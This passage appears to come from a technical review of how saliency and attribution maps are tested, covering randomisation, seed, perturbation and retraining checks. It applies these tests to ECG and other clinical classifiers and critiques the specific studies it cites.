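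Randomising the weights can also change a map by making the network rougher. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests this as a reason why gradients become noisier after randomisation. If so, part of the change comes from added noise in the randomised network's map, and is weak evidence of how well the original map described the trained network.

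### Two revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two revisions. The first reduces noise before the comparison. It makes $N$ slightly noisy copies of the input, computes a map of each for both networks, and compares the averages:

$$q = \rho\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N e_i,\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \hat e_i\right)$$

Here $e_i$ is the trained network's map for copy $i$, $\hat e_i$ is the randomised network's map, and $\rho$ is a similarity measure such as SSIM. A lower $q$ is better. The results stabilise with about 50 copies.

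As expected, averaging made the gradient methods look worse, since it removed noise that had lowered their similarity, but it hardly affected guided backpropagation. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only modestly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Averaging plain gradients over noisy copies also produces SmoothGrad, so the test no longer assesses the map that a user of the plain gradient would see.

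This version of the test randomises the weights from the input layer upwards. In either order, accuracy fell to chance as soon as one layer was randomised, but the maps changed more when the lowest layers were randomised first. Guided backpropagation maps, which had seemed almost unaffected by the weights, also changed. Chance-level accuracy therefore doesn't mean that a network processes its input in a completely new way.

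The second revision avoids comparing the two maps directly. It measures how much the entropy of the map rises when the whole network becomes random:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Hedström and colleagues compute the entropy $\xi$ by dividing the range of scores into 100 bins, finding the share of scores in each bin and applying Shannon's formula to the shares. This differs from both spectral entropy and map entropy. An ECG map with 100 samples at 1 and 3,500 at 0 fills two bins and has an entropy of 0.18 bits. Random scores spread evenly over the range have an entropy of 6.64 bits. A method that returns such random scores for every network gets $q = 0$, but it would rank among the best on the original test.

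However, dividing by $\xi(e)$ gives some maps a large advantage. If the random network's map has 6.64 bits, the two-valued map above scores about 35, while a more varied map that started at 4 bits scores only 0.66. The test also assumes that a random network should have a more complex map. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports a counterexample in which LIME and KernelSHAP returned constant maps for a fully random ResNet-50, because its output no longer depended on the image regions they switched on and off. These maps are correct, but a constant map has zero entropy because it fills only one bin, so $q$ is −1, the worst possible score.

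No explanation method was consistently best on the entropy test across four combinations of dataset and network. Random maps ranked lower than in the original test, though not always last. Hedström and colleagues also scored the reliability of the tests from 0 to 1, by checking whether their results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. The entropy test scored highest in nine of the 16 settings and the averaging test in the other seven, but the average scores were close, at 0.65 for the entropy test, 0.62 for the averaging test and 0.61 for the original. The revisions fix particular faults, but the test still cannot be trusted to rank explanation methods.

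### Randomisation tests in 2026

Recent papers still disagree on how to measure the change in maps after weights are randomised. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of a VGG16 and compared SplitLRP maps from before and after. The rank correlation was about 1.00, which looks like a complete failure of the test, but the SSIM was between 0.45 and 0.56. *Playing the network backward* leaves out SSIM because of the objection about noise.

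Cosine similarity, another common choice, is misleading for smooth maps without negative scores. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one method's maps from before and after full randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, but they shared only 10.9% of the patches in the top tenth, where chance alone would give 10%. If two unrelated maps each have scores with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, their cosine similarity is $1/(1 + 0.2^2) = 0.96$, because the shared mean outweighs the variation around it.

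*FedXCrop* (2026) shows how layer order affects the verdict. For a plant disease classifier and 40 leaf images, the rank correlations were as follows.

| Layers randomised | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier layer | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails and mostly reflects low-level image structure. The first two rows are weak evidence for this because the lower layers were intact, so a faithful map would also have kept much of its structure. When the whole network is randomised, the gap between the methods is only 0.08.

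A better baseline for the last row would be the similarity between the maps of two random networks. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) makes this comparison for a weather model, using Integrated Gradients and five random sets of weights. The trained model's maps were always less similar to the random models' maps than those were to each other, so training changed the maps more than redrawing the random weights did. If the two similarities had been equal, this comparison could not have distinguished the trained model's maps from those of another random network.

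Some researchers still score a method by how much its maps change. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers and scores each method by one minus the absolute correlation, so pure noise would score highest. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) more cautiously treats passing as necessary but not sufficient. For example, KernelSHAP with 25 copies of an ECG would pass because its maps of a trained and a random network would have almost nothing in common, even though those maps are nearly all sampling error.

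### Changing only the random seed

Explaining the same input repeatedly with different random seeds isolates the error caused by the explanation method's own randomness, as in Covert and Lee's 250 runs of KernelSHAP. LIME also suits this test because it draws a new sample at every call (*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, 2024). *OptiLIME* (2020) identifies this sampling step as the major source of LIME's instability.

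The correlation between two runs gives the amount of noise directly. Write each map as a shared part $S$ plus noise, $A_1 = S + N_1$ and $A_2 = S + N_2$. If the noise is independent of $S$ and between runs, and has the same variance both times, the only thing the maps have in common is $S$. Their covariance is then the variance of $S$, and

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(S)}{\mathrm{Var}(S) + \mathrm{Var}(N)}$$

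So the correlation is the signal's share of the variance in each map. A correlation of 0.8 means that 20% of the variance is noise. People square the correlation when they use one variable to predict another, but doing so here would be a mistake because both maps are noisy.

The earlier example of Shapley sampling had a standard error of 0.02 with 25 orderings. If 100 samples of the ECG have a true score of 0.05 and the rest have zero, the variance of the signal is 0.0000675 and that of the noise is 0.0004. Two runs would have a correlation of only 0.14. With 400 orderings, the correlation would be 0.73. A user can predict this improvement from the first two runs. If the correlation between single runs is $r$, the signal's share in an average of $m$ runs is

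$$\frac{mr}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

and for $r = 0.14$ and $m = 16$ this gives about 0.73.

The formula needs the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, not the rank correlation. With 3,600 independently noisy scores, an estimated correlation of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.006, but with 36 segments it is about 0.06, so a segmented map needs more than two runs. A low correlation can also mean there is little signal to find. If every sample matters equally, the correct map is flat, its variance is zero, and two runs have a correlation near zero however small the noise is.

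Repeated runs can also be used to correct the weight randomisation test for noise. If the correlation between runs is 0.5 for the trained network and 0.4 for the random one, noise limits the correlation between the two networks' maps to $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.4} = 0.45$, even if the underlying maps are identical. An observed correlation of 0.3 then corresponds to 0.67 without noise. The correction accounts for sampling error but not for the fine grain of a plain gradient, which is the same on every run.

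The test also misses fixed artefacts, for the same reason. $S$ contains everything the runs share, whether or not it comes from the classifier. Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT make no random draws, so both get a correlation of exactly 1, even if upsampling has moved Grad-CAM's peak or DeepLIFT's reference is misleading. The map contains at least as much self-noise as the test finds, provided the artefact and the model signal are not negatively correlated. The test cannot detect predictable self-noise, which Kelly and Blake regard as the next best thing to having very little self-noise.

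Removing the randomness can therefore improve the score without improving the map. *OptiLIME* describes a version of LIME that uses training examples near the input instead of a random sample. It is stable but may approximate the classifier badly where there are few such examples. Fixing the seed is an even simpler way to reach a correlation of 1, but the map still contains the error from that one random sample. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) mentions earlier researchers who dealt with the variation more openly. They found that LIME coloured different parts of an image on different runs, and they combined the runs into one picture.

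### Changing the input slightly

Two ECGs that differ only by a little electrical interference should usually have the same explanation. Yeh and colleagues measure this by maximum sensitivity, the largest change in the map when the input $x$ moves by at most $r$:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max} = \max_{\lVert y - x\rVert \le r} \lVert \Phi(f, y) - \Phi(f, x)\rVert$$

Here $\Phi(f, x)$ is the map for classifier $f$ and input $x$. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the map by the change in the input and look for the largest ratio nearby. This is the local Lipschitz estimate:

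$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\lVert y - x\rVert \le r} \frac{\lVert \Phi(f, y) - \Phi(f, x)\rVert}{\lVert y - x\rVert}$$

Maximum sensitivity is at most $r$ times this ratio. For the plain gradient of a ReLU network, the ratio can be infinite because the gradient jumps when a unit switches on, but the jump itself is finite.

For the toy classifier $\sin(x) + 0.05\sin(40x)$ at $x = 0$ with $r = 0.1$, the plain gradient has a maximum sensitivity of 4.0, because the slope falls from 3 to −1 within that radius. Its Lipschitz estimate is about 58. SmoothGrad with a noise width of 0.1 has a maximum sensitivity of about 0.006 if it averages over enough noisy copies.

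In practice, software searches for the largest change by trying many nearby inputs, so a longer search can raise the value but not lower it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 tries for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which were slower. For one photograph of a dog, the search found a version that looked the same and got almost the same probability (0.7307 instead of 0.7308), yet had a very different gradient map. On handwritten digits, LIME was the most sensitive method.

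Part of LIME's result may be sampling error. If a method makes new random draws for each map, its maps differ even for the same input, and dividing that difference by a tiny distance between inputs makes the ratio arbitrarily large. In the Shapley example with 25 orderings, two maps of the same ECG would typically be 1.7 apart, more than three times the length of the true map (0.5). Researchers can address this by using the same random draws for both inputs, or by first measuring the variation between seeds and reporting it separately.

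Low sensitivity alone is weak evidence that an explanation is good, because a method that returns the same map for every input has a maximum sensitivity of zero, as Yeh and colleagues point out. They therefore look for changes that lower both sensitivity and infidelity, and they prove that smoothing can do so under certain conditions. On MNIST, SmoothGrad reduced the plain gradient's sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet, for the gradient multiplied by the input, sensitivity fell from 1.16 to 0.59, but infidelity fell only from 0.25 to 0.24. The two goals can also conflict. On ImageNet, the explanation with the lowest infidelity (0.04), which was built to minimise infidelity, had the highest sensitivity (1.33).

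### When the map should change

If a map changes while the output stays nearly the same, the map isn't necessarily wrong, because the classifier may now be relying on a different part of the input. Consider an ECG with two early beats and a classifier that scores each beat and outputs the larger score. The scores are 0.70 and 0.69, so the first beat determines the output. If a little interference lowers the first score to 0.68, the second beat determines the output instead. The output falls by only 0.01, but a correct map moves from the first beat to the second.

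A classifier's smoothness limits how much some maps can change. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) proves a limit for exact SHAP values. If the classifier's output changes by at most $L$ times the change in the input, the map changes by at most $2\sqrt{d}\,L$ times the change in the input, where $d$ is the number of inputs. For a 3,600-sample ECG this factor is $120L$, so the guarantee is very loose. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives a limit for SmoothGrad that does not depend on the number of inputs, but rises with the classifier's steepest gradient and falls as the noise gets wider.

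Whether an unstable map counts as noisy also depends on the size of the input change the user cares about. In the toy example, the slopes of 3 and −1 are both exact and correctly predict the effect of a tiny step. For a step of 0.1, they predict changes of +0.30 and −0.10, but the output changes by +0.06 and +0.14. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also make the answer depend on the explanation's purpose, as in the earlier case of the ripple that SmoothGrad removes. They add that an explanation may have to be more stable than the model if the user wants to learn about the underlying phenomenon, such as a heart condition.

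One test changes the input and the classifier together so that every output stays the same, which makes any change in the map unwanted. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) attributes it to Kindermans and colleagues. On an ECG, the test would raise the whole trace by 0.3 millivolts and adjust the first layer to subtract the 0.3 again. The plain gradient does not change. But if the gradient at a sample is 0.1 and the voltage is 1.0 millivolt, the gradient multiplied by the input rises from 0.10 to 0.13. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline makes the same error when the classifier is linear, and raising the baseline by 0.3 as well corrects it.

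### Training the model again

Two networks with the same design and training data can learn to rely on different evidence if they start from different random weights. For example, an early ventricular beat is often followed by a longer pause. One ECG network might learn the shape of the beat and another the pause, and both could be equally accurate. Their maps should then differ, so a test that requires the same map from every retrained network would penalise a faithful explanation method.

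Yeh and colleagues showed that two highly accurate models can rely on different evidence. They put a picture of a bird or a frog in one half of an image and its caption in the other, and trained two models to over 95% accuracy. The first relied on the picture and the second on the caption, because the picture was often wrong in the second model's data. Given only the caption, the first model was right half the time and the second 98% of the time.

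Sixteen people then looked at maps and guessed which half each model used. They were right 88% of the time with an explanation built to minimise infidelity for these two halves, but 47% of the time with the plain gradient and 53% with Integrated Gradients, both close to chance. Maps can therefore look similar even when models base their predictions on completely different information, so agreement between retrained models is weak evidence too. The two models had different training data, so the experiment does not measure how often this happens when a model is retrained on the same data.

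Combining retraining with repeated runs separates some of the causes of variation in the maps. Suppose two maps of the same ECG have a correlation of 0.8 when only the explanation method's random seed differs, and 0.5 when they come from two separately trained networks. If the maps have equal variance, half of the variation is common to both networks, 30% is specific to each network, and 20% is sampling noise. The common half still includes fixed artefacts, such as those from upsampling or a poor baseline.

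The 30% could reflect a real difference in what the networks rely on, or small-scale variation in their gradients that has little to do with their decisions. A crossed deletion test can help distinguish these. If the difference is real, removing what network A's map highlights should lower A's output more than removing what B's map highlights, and the reverse should hold for B. If both maps work equally well on both networks, the difference between them probably doesn't matter for the classification.

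Averaging the maps of several retrained networks would remove much of the noise, but it would also hide real differences between the networks. If half of them use the early beat and half use the pause, the average highlights both. A wearable device runs only one network, and a cardiologist checking its alarm needs to know which evidence that network used.

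## Results on ECG and other clinical classifiers

*Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of attribution maps on ECG networks. It combines retraining, weight randomisation and altered inputs, and applies 12 explanation methods to 90 networks, producing more than 1.5 million maps.

Arends and colleagues used 873,710 ECGs that a hospital in Utrecht recorded from 192,257 patients between 1997 and 2020. They trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each of nine diagnoses: normal (sinus) rhythm, slow and fast sinus rhythm, atrial fibrillation, first-degree atrioventricular block, left and right bundle branch block, low QRS voltage and a thickened left ventricle. They repeated the training ten times with different starting weights. Each network received a median beat instead of the full ten-second recording. The ECG machine's software computes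 this single representative heartbeat by lining up all the beats in the recording. The test set had 1,351 ECGs from 250 patients whose recordings were not in the training data.

The classifiers were accurate, with an average AUROC above 0.95 for every diagnosis. AUROC is the probability that a network scores a random ECG with the diagnosis above a random one without it, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance.

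Median beats have no rhythm. Doctors recognise atrial fibrillation largely by the irregular spacing of the beats, but a network given one beat has to rely on its shape, such as a missing P wave. Slow and fast rhythms are defined by heart rate, which a single beat shows only indirectly, for example through the time from the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, which shortens as the heart speeds up. An occasional premature beat, like the one in Kelly and Blake's example, would disappear from the median. The study therefore covers classifiers of beat shape and provides little evidence about maps that should pick out one beat among many.

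### Agreement between methods

Before comparing the methods' maps, Arends and colleagues smoothed them with a Savitzky–Golay filter, which fits a cubic curve to each stretch of 31 samples (62 milliseconds). It removes about 93% of the variance of white noise. If two methods return the same smooth signal and each adds independent white noise with as much variance as the signal, filtering raises the correlation between their maps from 0.5 to about 0.93.

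Even so, most of the correlations were low. Fine grain can't be the main reason, because the filter had removed most of it. The methods must have highlighted different parts of the beat.

The methods that did agree mostly use similar calculations. Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input had a correlation of 0.96 with GradientSHAP. Both belong to a group of methods that compare the input with a baseline. The lowest correlation in that group was 0.34, for DeepLiftSHAP, a version of DeepLIFT that averages over several references. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM had a correlation of 0.37 with each other, but both had correlations below 0.10 with Grad-CAM.

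Arends and colleagues sensibly treat these figures as a description of the methods, not a measure of error. The gradient multiplied by the input gives high scores to tall waves, while the plain gradient does so wherever a small change in voltage would change the classifier's output. A reader therefore can't interpret an ECG map without knowing which method produced it.

### Ten networks for each diagnosis

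For most methods, saliency maps of the same ECG from two separately trained networks had an average correlation between 0.41 and 0.65. SmoothGrad was the most consistent, at 0.82, and Guided Grad-CAM was the least consistent, at 0.29.

Consistency, averaged over the methods, was highest for first-degree atrioventricular block (0.62) and lowest for low QRS voltage and a thickened left ventricle (both 0.54). The difference is small but makes some sense, because the block appears as one long interval between the P wave and the QRS complex, while the other two diagnoses depend on the height of the QRS complex across several leads, so different networks could rely on different leads. The paper also gives an overall average of 0.52, which is hard to reconcile with averages of at least 0.54 for every diagnosis.

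Arends and colleagues count the variation against the explanation methods, citing a principle from Sundararajan and colleagues that functionally equivalent networks should have the same attributions. But two networks are functionally equivalent only if they give identical outputs on every input, and ten networks with similar accuracy need not do that. Integrated Gradients depends only on the function a network computes, so it satisfies the principle by construction. If its maps differ between two networks, the networks must compute different functions. Arends and colleagues themselves suggest that training leads to different but equally valid internal representations.

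Sampling error probably explains little of the variation either. Several of the methods use no random sampling, and for those that do, Arends and colleagues increased the number of samples until the maps stopped changing visibly. Most of the difference between two maps therefore comes from the networks. The networks may rely on different evidence, or their gradients may just differ in fine detail. The study has no crossed deletion test to distinguish these explanations.

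The low correlations are still a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn about a disease from a saliency map. If the map for a network trained to detect a poorly understood condition highlights the T wave, the map from another training run on the same data might highlight something else. Arends and colleagues warn specifically against using maps this way. Retraining the network several times before drawing a conclusion would be an easy precaution.

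Grad-CAM's correlations varied more than those of any other method, with a standard deviation of 0.39, possibly because of its low resolution. If maps have only six independent values, as in Kelly and Blake's network, the correlation between two unrelated maps has a standard deviation of about 0.45, so a single correlation can be very high or very low by chance.

### Randomised weights

To save computing time, Arends and colleagues ran the weight randomisation test on only one of the atrial fibrillation networks, working down from the output layer. All the methods' correlations with the original maps fell within the first three steps, about as fast as the network's accuracy. Most ended near zero, but those for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation fell more slowly and didn't reach zero even when the whole network was random.

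Arends and colleagues conclude that these three methods do not depend fully on what the network learned, and that clinicians could rely on maps that have little to do with the prediction. The finding for guided backpropagation fits the earlier results on photographs, where its maps resembled the output of an edge detector.

The conclusion is weaker for the other two. Arends and colleagues used Captum, which by default returns absolute values for the plain gradient. Absolute scores can stay correlated after randomisation even when signed ones don't, so methods that keep the sign have an advantage here. If Arends and colleagues kept the default, some of the remaining correlation comes from the missing signs. Comparing the maps of two random networks would show how much.

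That comparison would also help interpret SmoothGrad's correlation of 0.82 between retrained networks. Part of the correlation may come from the shape of the heartbeat, which every network receives as input, rather than from anything the networks all learned.

### Replacing 30% of the beat

The last experiment used a version of ROAD, which fills gaps by interpolating from neighbouring samples and adds a little noise. Arends and colleagues replaced the 1% of data points with the highest absolute scores and repeated this 30 times.

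| Method | AUROC after replacing 30% of the points |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | about 0.50 |
| DeepLiftSHAP, gradient multiplied by input, plain gradient | about 0.65 |
| Most other methods | about 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.92 |

The networks could no longer distinguish ECGs with a diagnosis from those without it when SmoothGrad selected the points, but they worked almost as well as before when Grad-CAM selected them.

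AUROC suits this kind of test better than the class probability because it depends only on how the network ranks the ECGs. If the replacement makes every trace look odd and lowers every output by the same amount, the average probability falls but the AUROC stays the same. A fall to 0.50 means that the network lost the information that separated the two groups.

The size of the fall is harder to interpret, because Arends and colleagues don't mention a random order for comparison. The added noise had a standard deviation of 0.25. If the unit is millivolts, that is more than the height of many P waves, so replacing points scattered across the beat could do a lot of damage wherever they were. Grad-CAM can't scatter its points this way. It uses a layer where the leads have already been mixed, so it gives all eight leads the same score at each moment, and its top 30% is likely to be one or two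 continuous stretches. Scatter is less likely to explain why SmoothGrad outperformed the plain gradient, since SmoothGrad's maps are usually less grainy.

### High scores for tall waves

*Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* tests saliency methods on a task where it is easier to guess what the map should highlight. Wagner and colleagues trained networks to output the height of one wave, such as the P wave, in each of the twelve leads. When a network predicts the height of the P wave in lead V1, it should rely mainly on that wave, and its map should highlight it. They used PTB-XL, a public dataset of 21,799 ECGs, and ran six experiments, testing two network designs on each of the P wave, the R wave (the upward spike of the QRS complex) and the T wave.

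They call the share of the attribution that falls on the correct lead spatial specificity:

$$s_l = \frac{\lVert a_l \rVert}{\sum_{i=1}^{12} \lVert a_i \rVert}$$

Here $a_i$ is the part of the map that covers lead $i$, and $\lVert a_i \rVert$ is its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared scores. If all 12 leads have equal norms, the specificity is 1/12, or 0.08. If the correct lead's norm is three times that of each other lead, the specificity is 3/14, or 0.21.

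Integrated Gradients and LRP were the most specific methods in the six chest leads, while the plain gradient was the most specific in the six limb leads, where its results also varied less from one ECG to the next. But specificity is a doubtful target for the limb leads, because four of them can be calculated from the other two. For example, lead II is the sum of leads I and III, so a network could predict a wave's height in lead II from those two leads alone, and a faithful map would then give lead II a score of zero.

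The methods also differed in which part of the heartbeat they scored highest. Integrated Gradients, LRP and Grad-CAM gave the R peak the highest scores even when the network was predicting the height of the P wave or the T wave. According to the main text, only the plain gradient had its highest scores around the correct wave in all six experiments. Wagner and colleagues chose the plain gradient for the rest of their work mainly because of this result. However, a figure caption in the same paper contradicts the main text by stating that all four methods favoured the QRS complex, which makes the result less secure.

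Multiplying by the input explains some of the preference for the R peak. Suppose a linear network has a slope of 1 at a P-wave peak of 0.1 millivolts and 0.3 at an R peak of 1 millivolt. The plain gradient ranks the P wave first. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the P wave 0.1 and the R peak 0.3, so it ranks the R peak first. Both maps are correct for this network. Wagner and colleagues also accept that a network might use the R peak to find its place within the beat, in which case a high score there would be correct.

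*Beyond Local Inspection* (2026) found the same preference in classifiers. It applied 13 gradient-based methods to four networks trained on PTB-XL and compared the saliency maps with the regions that clinical guidelines use for each diagnosis. These regions are close to the flat line for atrioventricular block and reduced blood supply to the heart muscle, while the region for the two bundle branch blocks is the tall QRS complex. Several methods produced much the same pattern for every diagnosis, with scores that followed the height of the trace. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad spread their scores more evenly, and their maps changed with the diagnosis.

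A saliency method that simply highlights the high parts of the trace will look excellent on bundle branch block and poor on atrioventricular block, regardless of which parts the network uses. Tests of a method on ECGs should therefore include a diagnosis whose evidence lies in a low part of the trace. However, the study measures agreement with guidelines, and a network can be accurate without following them.

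In *Evaluating gradient-based explanation methods for neural network ECG analysis using heatmaps*, Storås, Mæland and colleagues (2024) also used a network that predicts ECG measurements, in their case both intervals and amplitudes. They compared nine explanation methods by altering the input and by asking medical experts. Some methods were clearly worse than others, but the best one depended on the measurement. They recommend trying several methods, which is reasonable if the user then chooses between them with a test. A user who instead picks the most convincing of nine maps is likely to pick the one that matches their expectations.

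### Averaging maps over patients

Wagner and colleagues lined up the plain-gradient maps by heartbeat and averaged them over the 100 ECGs with the strongest prediction for each diagnosis. For a thickened left ventricle, average attribution was highest at the R peaks in leads V5, V1 and V6. A common clinical rule for this diagnosis uses the R wave in V5 and the S wave (the dip after the R peak) in V1. For an old infarction at the front of the heart, nearly all the attribution fell between the start of the QRS complex and the R peak in V1 and V2, where cardiologists also look for signs of it.

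Averaging removes noise that varies from beat to beat or patient to patient, so the averaged maps are less noisy than any single map. They help an auditor who wants to know what a network generally relies on, but not a doctor with one patient, a use that Wagner and colleagues explicitly leave aside. Errors that occur in every map, such as a preference for tall waves, remain after averaging.

Even a clean average map doesn't show which feature of the highlighted wave mattered. In left bundle branch block, the QRS complex is too wide. The average map highlighted the complex in V1 but couldn't show whether the network used its width. Wagner and colleagues tested this with a different technique, which finds a direction in the network's hidden layers that corresponds to a clinical concept and checks whether moving in that direction raises the class score. They found that both networks used the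 width.

### Grad-CAM's mixed record

Wagner and colleagues describe Grad-CAM as the most popular explanation method for ECG networks, and it had the lowest spectral entropy in Kelly and Blake's comparison. But it did worst when Arends and colleagues replaced the highlighted parts of the beat. They cite a 2024 study by Goettling and colleagues that reached a similar result by altering segments of the ECG.

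An older comparison, *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (2022), scored eleven methods on three measures and ranked Grad-CAM first, although the test covered only two types of beat. Two of the measures, the localisation score and the pointing game, check whether the highest attribution scores fall in the right place.

The inputs may explain much of the difference. When one of many beats in a strip is abnormal, a coarse map can still locate it if the network's late layers have enough positions. In a single median beat, the map would have to separate a P wave from a QRS complex a fraction of a second later, and Grad-CAM usually can't. Grad-CAM's usefulness therefore depends on how many positions the chosen layer has and how far apart the relevant features are, both of which a user can work out before computing any maps.

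### Colouring the trace

The way an ECG is drawn can also affect the maps. Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026), in *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, trained two image classifiers to recognise heartbeats with a raised risk of a dangerous rhythm. One classifier received black-and-white pictures, and the other received pictures of the same beats with the area under the QT interval coloured in. The QT interval runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, and a long one can be a sign of danger. The colours followed a clinical chart that relates the interval's length to the heart rate.

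The training data came from 22 healthy volunteers in a drug trial. Hutchinson and colleagues then tested the networks on people with epilepsy in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. The first visit included 873 participants, 17 of them at risk, and a later visit included 168, seven of them at risk. At the first visit, the colour network had an AUROC of 0.903 and the black-and-white network had an AUROC of 0.719.

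The study compared eight explanation methods on the 125 at-risk beats from the first visit. Localisation measures how well a map concentrates on the QT region. Stability is the cosine similarity between repeated maps when the input changes slightly. Faithfulness is based on how much the risk score falls when the highlighted parts are removed. Each cell in the table gives the median for black and white, then for colour.

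| Method | Localisation | Stability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.805, 0.897 | 0.800, 0.985 | −0.116, 0.617 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.692, 0.801 | 0.601, 0.739 | 0.014, 0.628 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.634, 0.700 | 0.575, 0.741 | −0.146, 0.591 |
| Plain gradient | 0.695, 0.809 | 0.525, 0.704 | 0.023, 0.626 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.867, 0.905 | 0.813, 0.921 | −0.048, 0.620 |
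| Occlusion | 0.746, 0.804 | 0.993, 0.999 | −0.630, 0.818 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.673, 0.693 | 0.996, 0.999 | 0.000, 0.003 |
| LRP | 0.825, 0.736 | 0.008, 0.006 | −0.190, 0.517 |

Hutchinson and colleagues show that most of the colour network's large gain in faithfulness comes from its higher risk scores, not from better maps. The black-and-white network recognised only 23 of the 125 at-risk beats, while the colour network recognised 85. If a network gives a beat a risk score of 0.05, removing the part that matters most can lower the score by at most 0.05, however good the map is. Within the colour network, faithfulness and the predicted risk had a rank correlation above 0.9. On the 20 beats that both networks classified correctly, the colour network's advantage disappeared, and it reversed for Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient and GradientSHAP.

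This check is also useful beyond ECGs, because any comparison of saliency maps from two classifiers can go wrong in the same way if one classifier is more confident than the other. Restricting the comparison to inputs that both classify correctly removes much of the problem.

The gains in localisation and stability persisted on those 20 beats for six of the seven methods compared. Hutchinson and colleagues attribute these gains to the colour encoding. However, the colour fills the same QT region that the localisation measure rewards, so a method that responds to strong input would score higher there whatever the colours meant. They did not test pictures with arbitrary colours in the same area, but propose this control for later work. They also point out that the colours encode the rule that produced the risk labels, so the colour network had an easier task.

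The comparison also used only one trained network of each kind. Arends and colleagues found that retraining alone changes ECG maps considerably, so a difference between two single networks may partly be chance. The second visit gave similar results, but it used the same two networks and mostly the same people, so it can't show how much of the difference is chance. Training each version ten times would settle that question.

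Grad-CAM's row shows that a method can score high on stability without highlighting the parts of the input that most affect the prediction. Its maps hardly changed when the input did, yet removing what they highlighted had almost no effect on the risk score.

### Checks in arrhythmia studies

Researchers who build ECG classifiers have started to report tests of their saliency maps alongside accuracy. Fatima, Abadian and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification*, trained a network on single beats from the MIT-BIH database and explained it with Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. Removing the top 20% of features lowered the network's confidence by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% for random features. After they randomised the weights, the rank correlation between the new and original maps was 0.18.

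The random comparison makes the deletion result much more informative than a single figure, because it shows that the maps highlight features the network depends on. But the results don't distinguish between the two explanation methods, which Arends and colleagues found to behave very differently, so readers can't tell which to use.

Fatima and colleagues' test of stability is weaker. After they added noise to the ECGs, the average share of attribution on the QRS complex fell only from 61.4% to 58.9%, but a map's peak could move from the start of the complex to its end without changing this share. They also present the large share as agreement with clinical practice, but a method that favours tall waves would produce it too.

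Tahsin, Adarbah and Noore (2026), in *X-Beat*, used a network pretrained on photographs to classify ECG images into four classes, with a dataset of 928 images. They compared its Grad-CAM maps with those of a randomly initialised network and found a correlation of −0.038. The top 20% of each map had an intersection over union of 0.139. Two random selections of 20% would give about 0.11, so the two networks' maps were almost unrelated. This rules out maps that depend only on the architecture and the input image, but not maps that are pure noise.

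Unlike the maps, their other check casts doubt on whether the network relies mainly on the trace. Masking the centre of the picture, where most of the trace is, lowered the network's confidence by 0.599, and masking only the borders lowered it by 0.559. Either the network uses the borders nearly as much as the trace, or any large mask disrupts its predictions. The second explanation is plausible because the average confidence before masking was about 0.75. If the masking test covered the same images, either mask left an average of less than 0.20 for the original class, below the 0.25 that each of the four classes would get if confidence were spread evenly. Tahsin and colleagues acknowledge that the wider structure of the picture may contribute, but they still describe the predictions as based on clinically meaningful parts of the waveform.

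*Explainable deep learning-based classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White electrocardiographic signals* combines the usual sanity checks with a review by a cardiologist. In Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, an extra electrical connection links the upper and lower chambers of the heart. The cardiologist specializes in the syndrome but also co-wrote the study, so the review isn't fully independent.

Under the reporting checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, researchers should report at least one randomisation check, one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. Fatima and colleagues report at least one of each. The checklist is a useful minimum, but a researcher can satisfy it with a stability measure that almost any map would pass. Under the checklist, researchers should also state which known weaknesses of a method apply to their data. For ECGs, these should include the preference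 for tall waves and, for Grad-CAM, the number of positions in the layer.

### Medical images

Radiologists encountered these problems earlier. Arends and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Arun and colleagues, who assessed how reliably saliency maps locate abnormalities in medical images. The study is one of their sources for three findings: some methods return nearly the same map after weight randomisation, different methods explain the same image differently, and maps often miss the regions that experts marked. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on another study in which all the widely used saliency methods did worse than human experts.

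A map can still be faithful when experts disagree with it. A network might recognise a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors inserted to treat it, and a faithful map would then highlight the drain instead of the lung.

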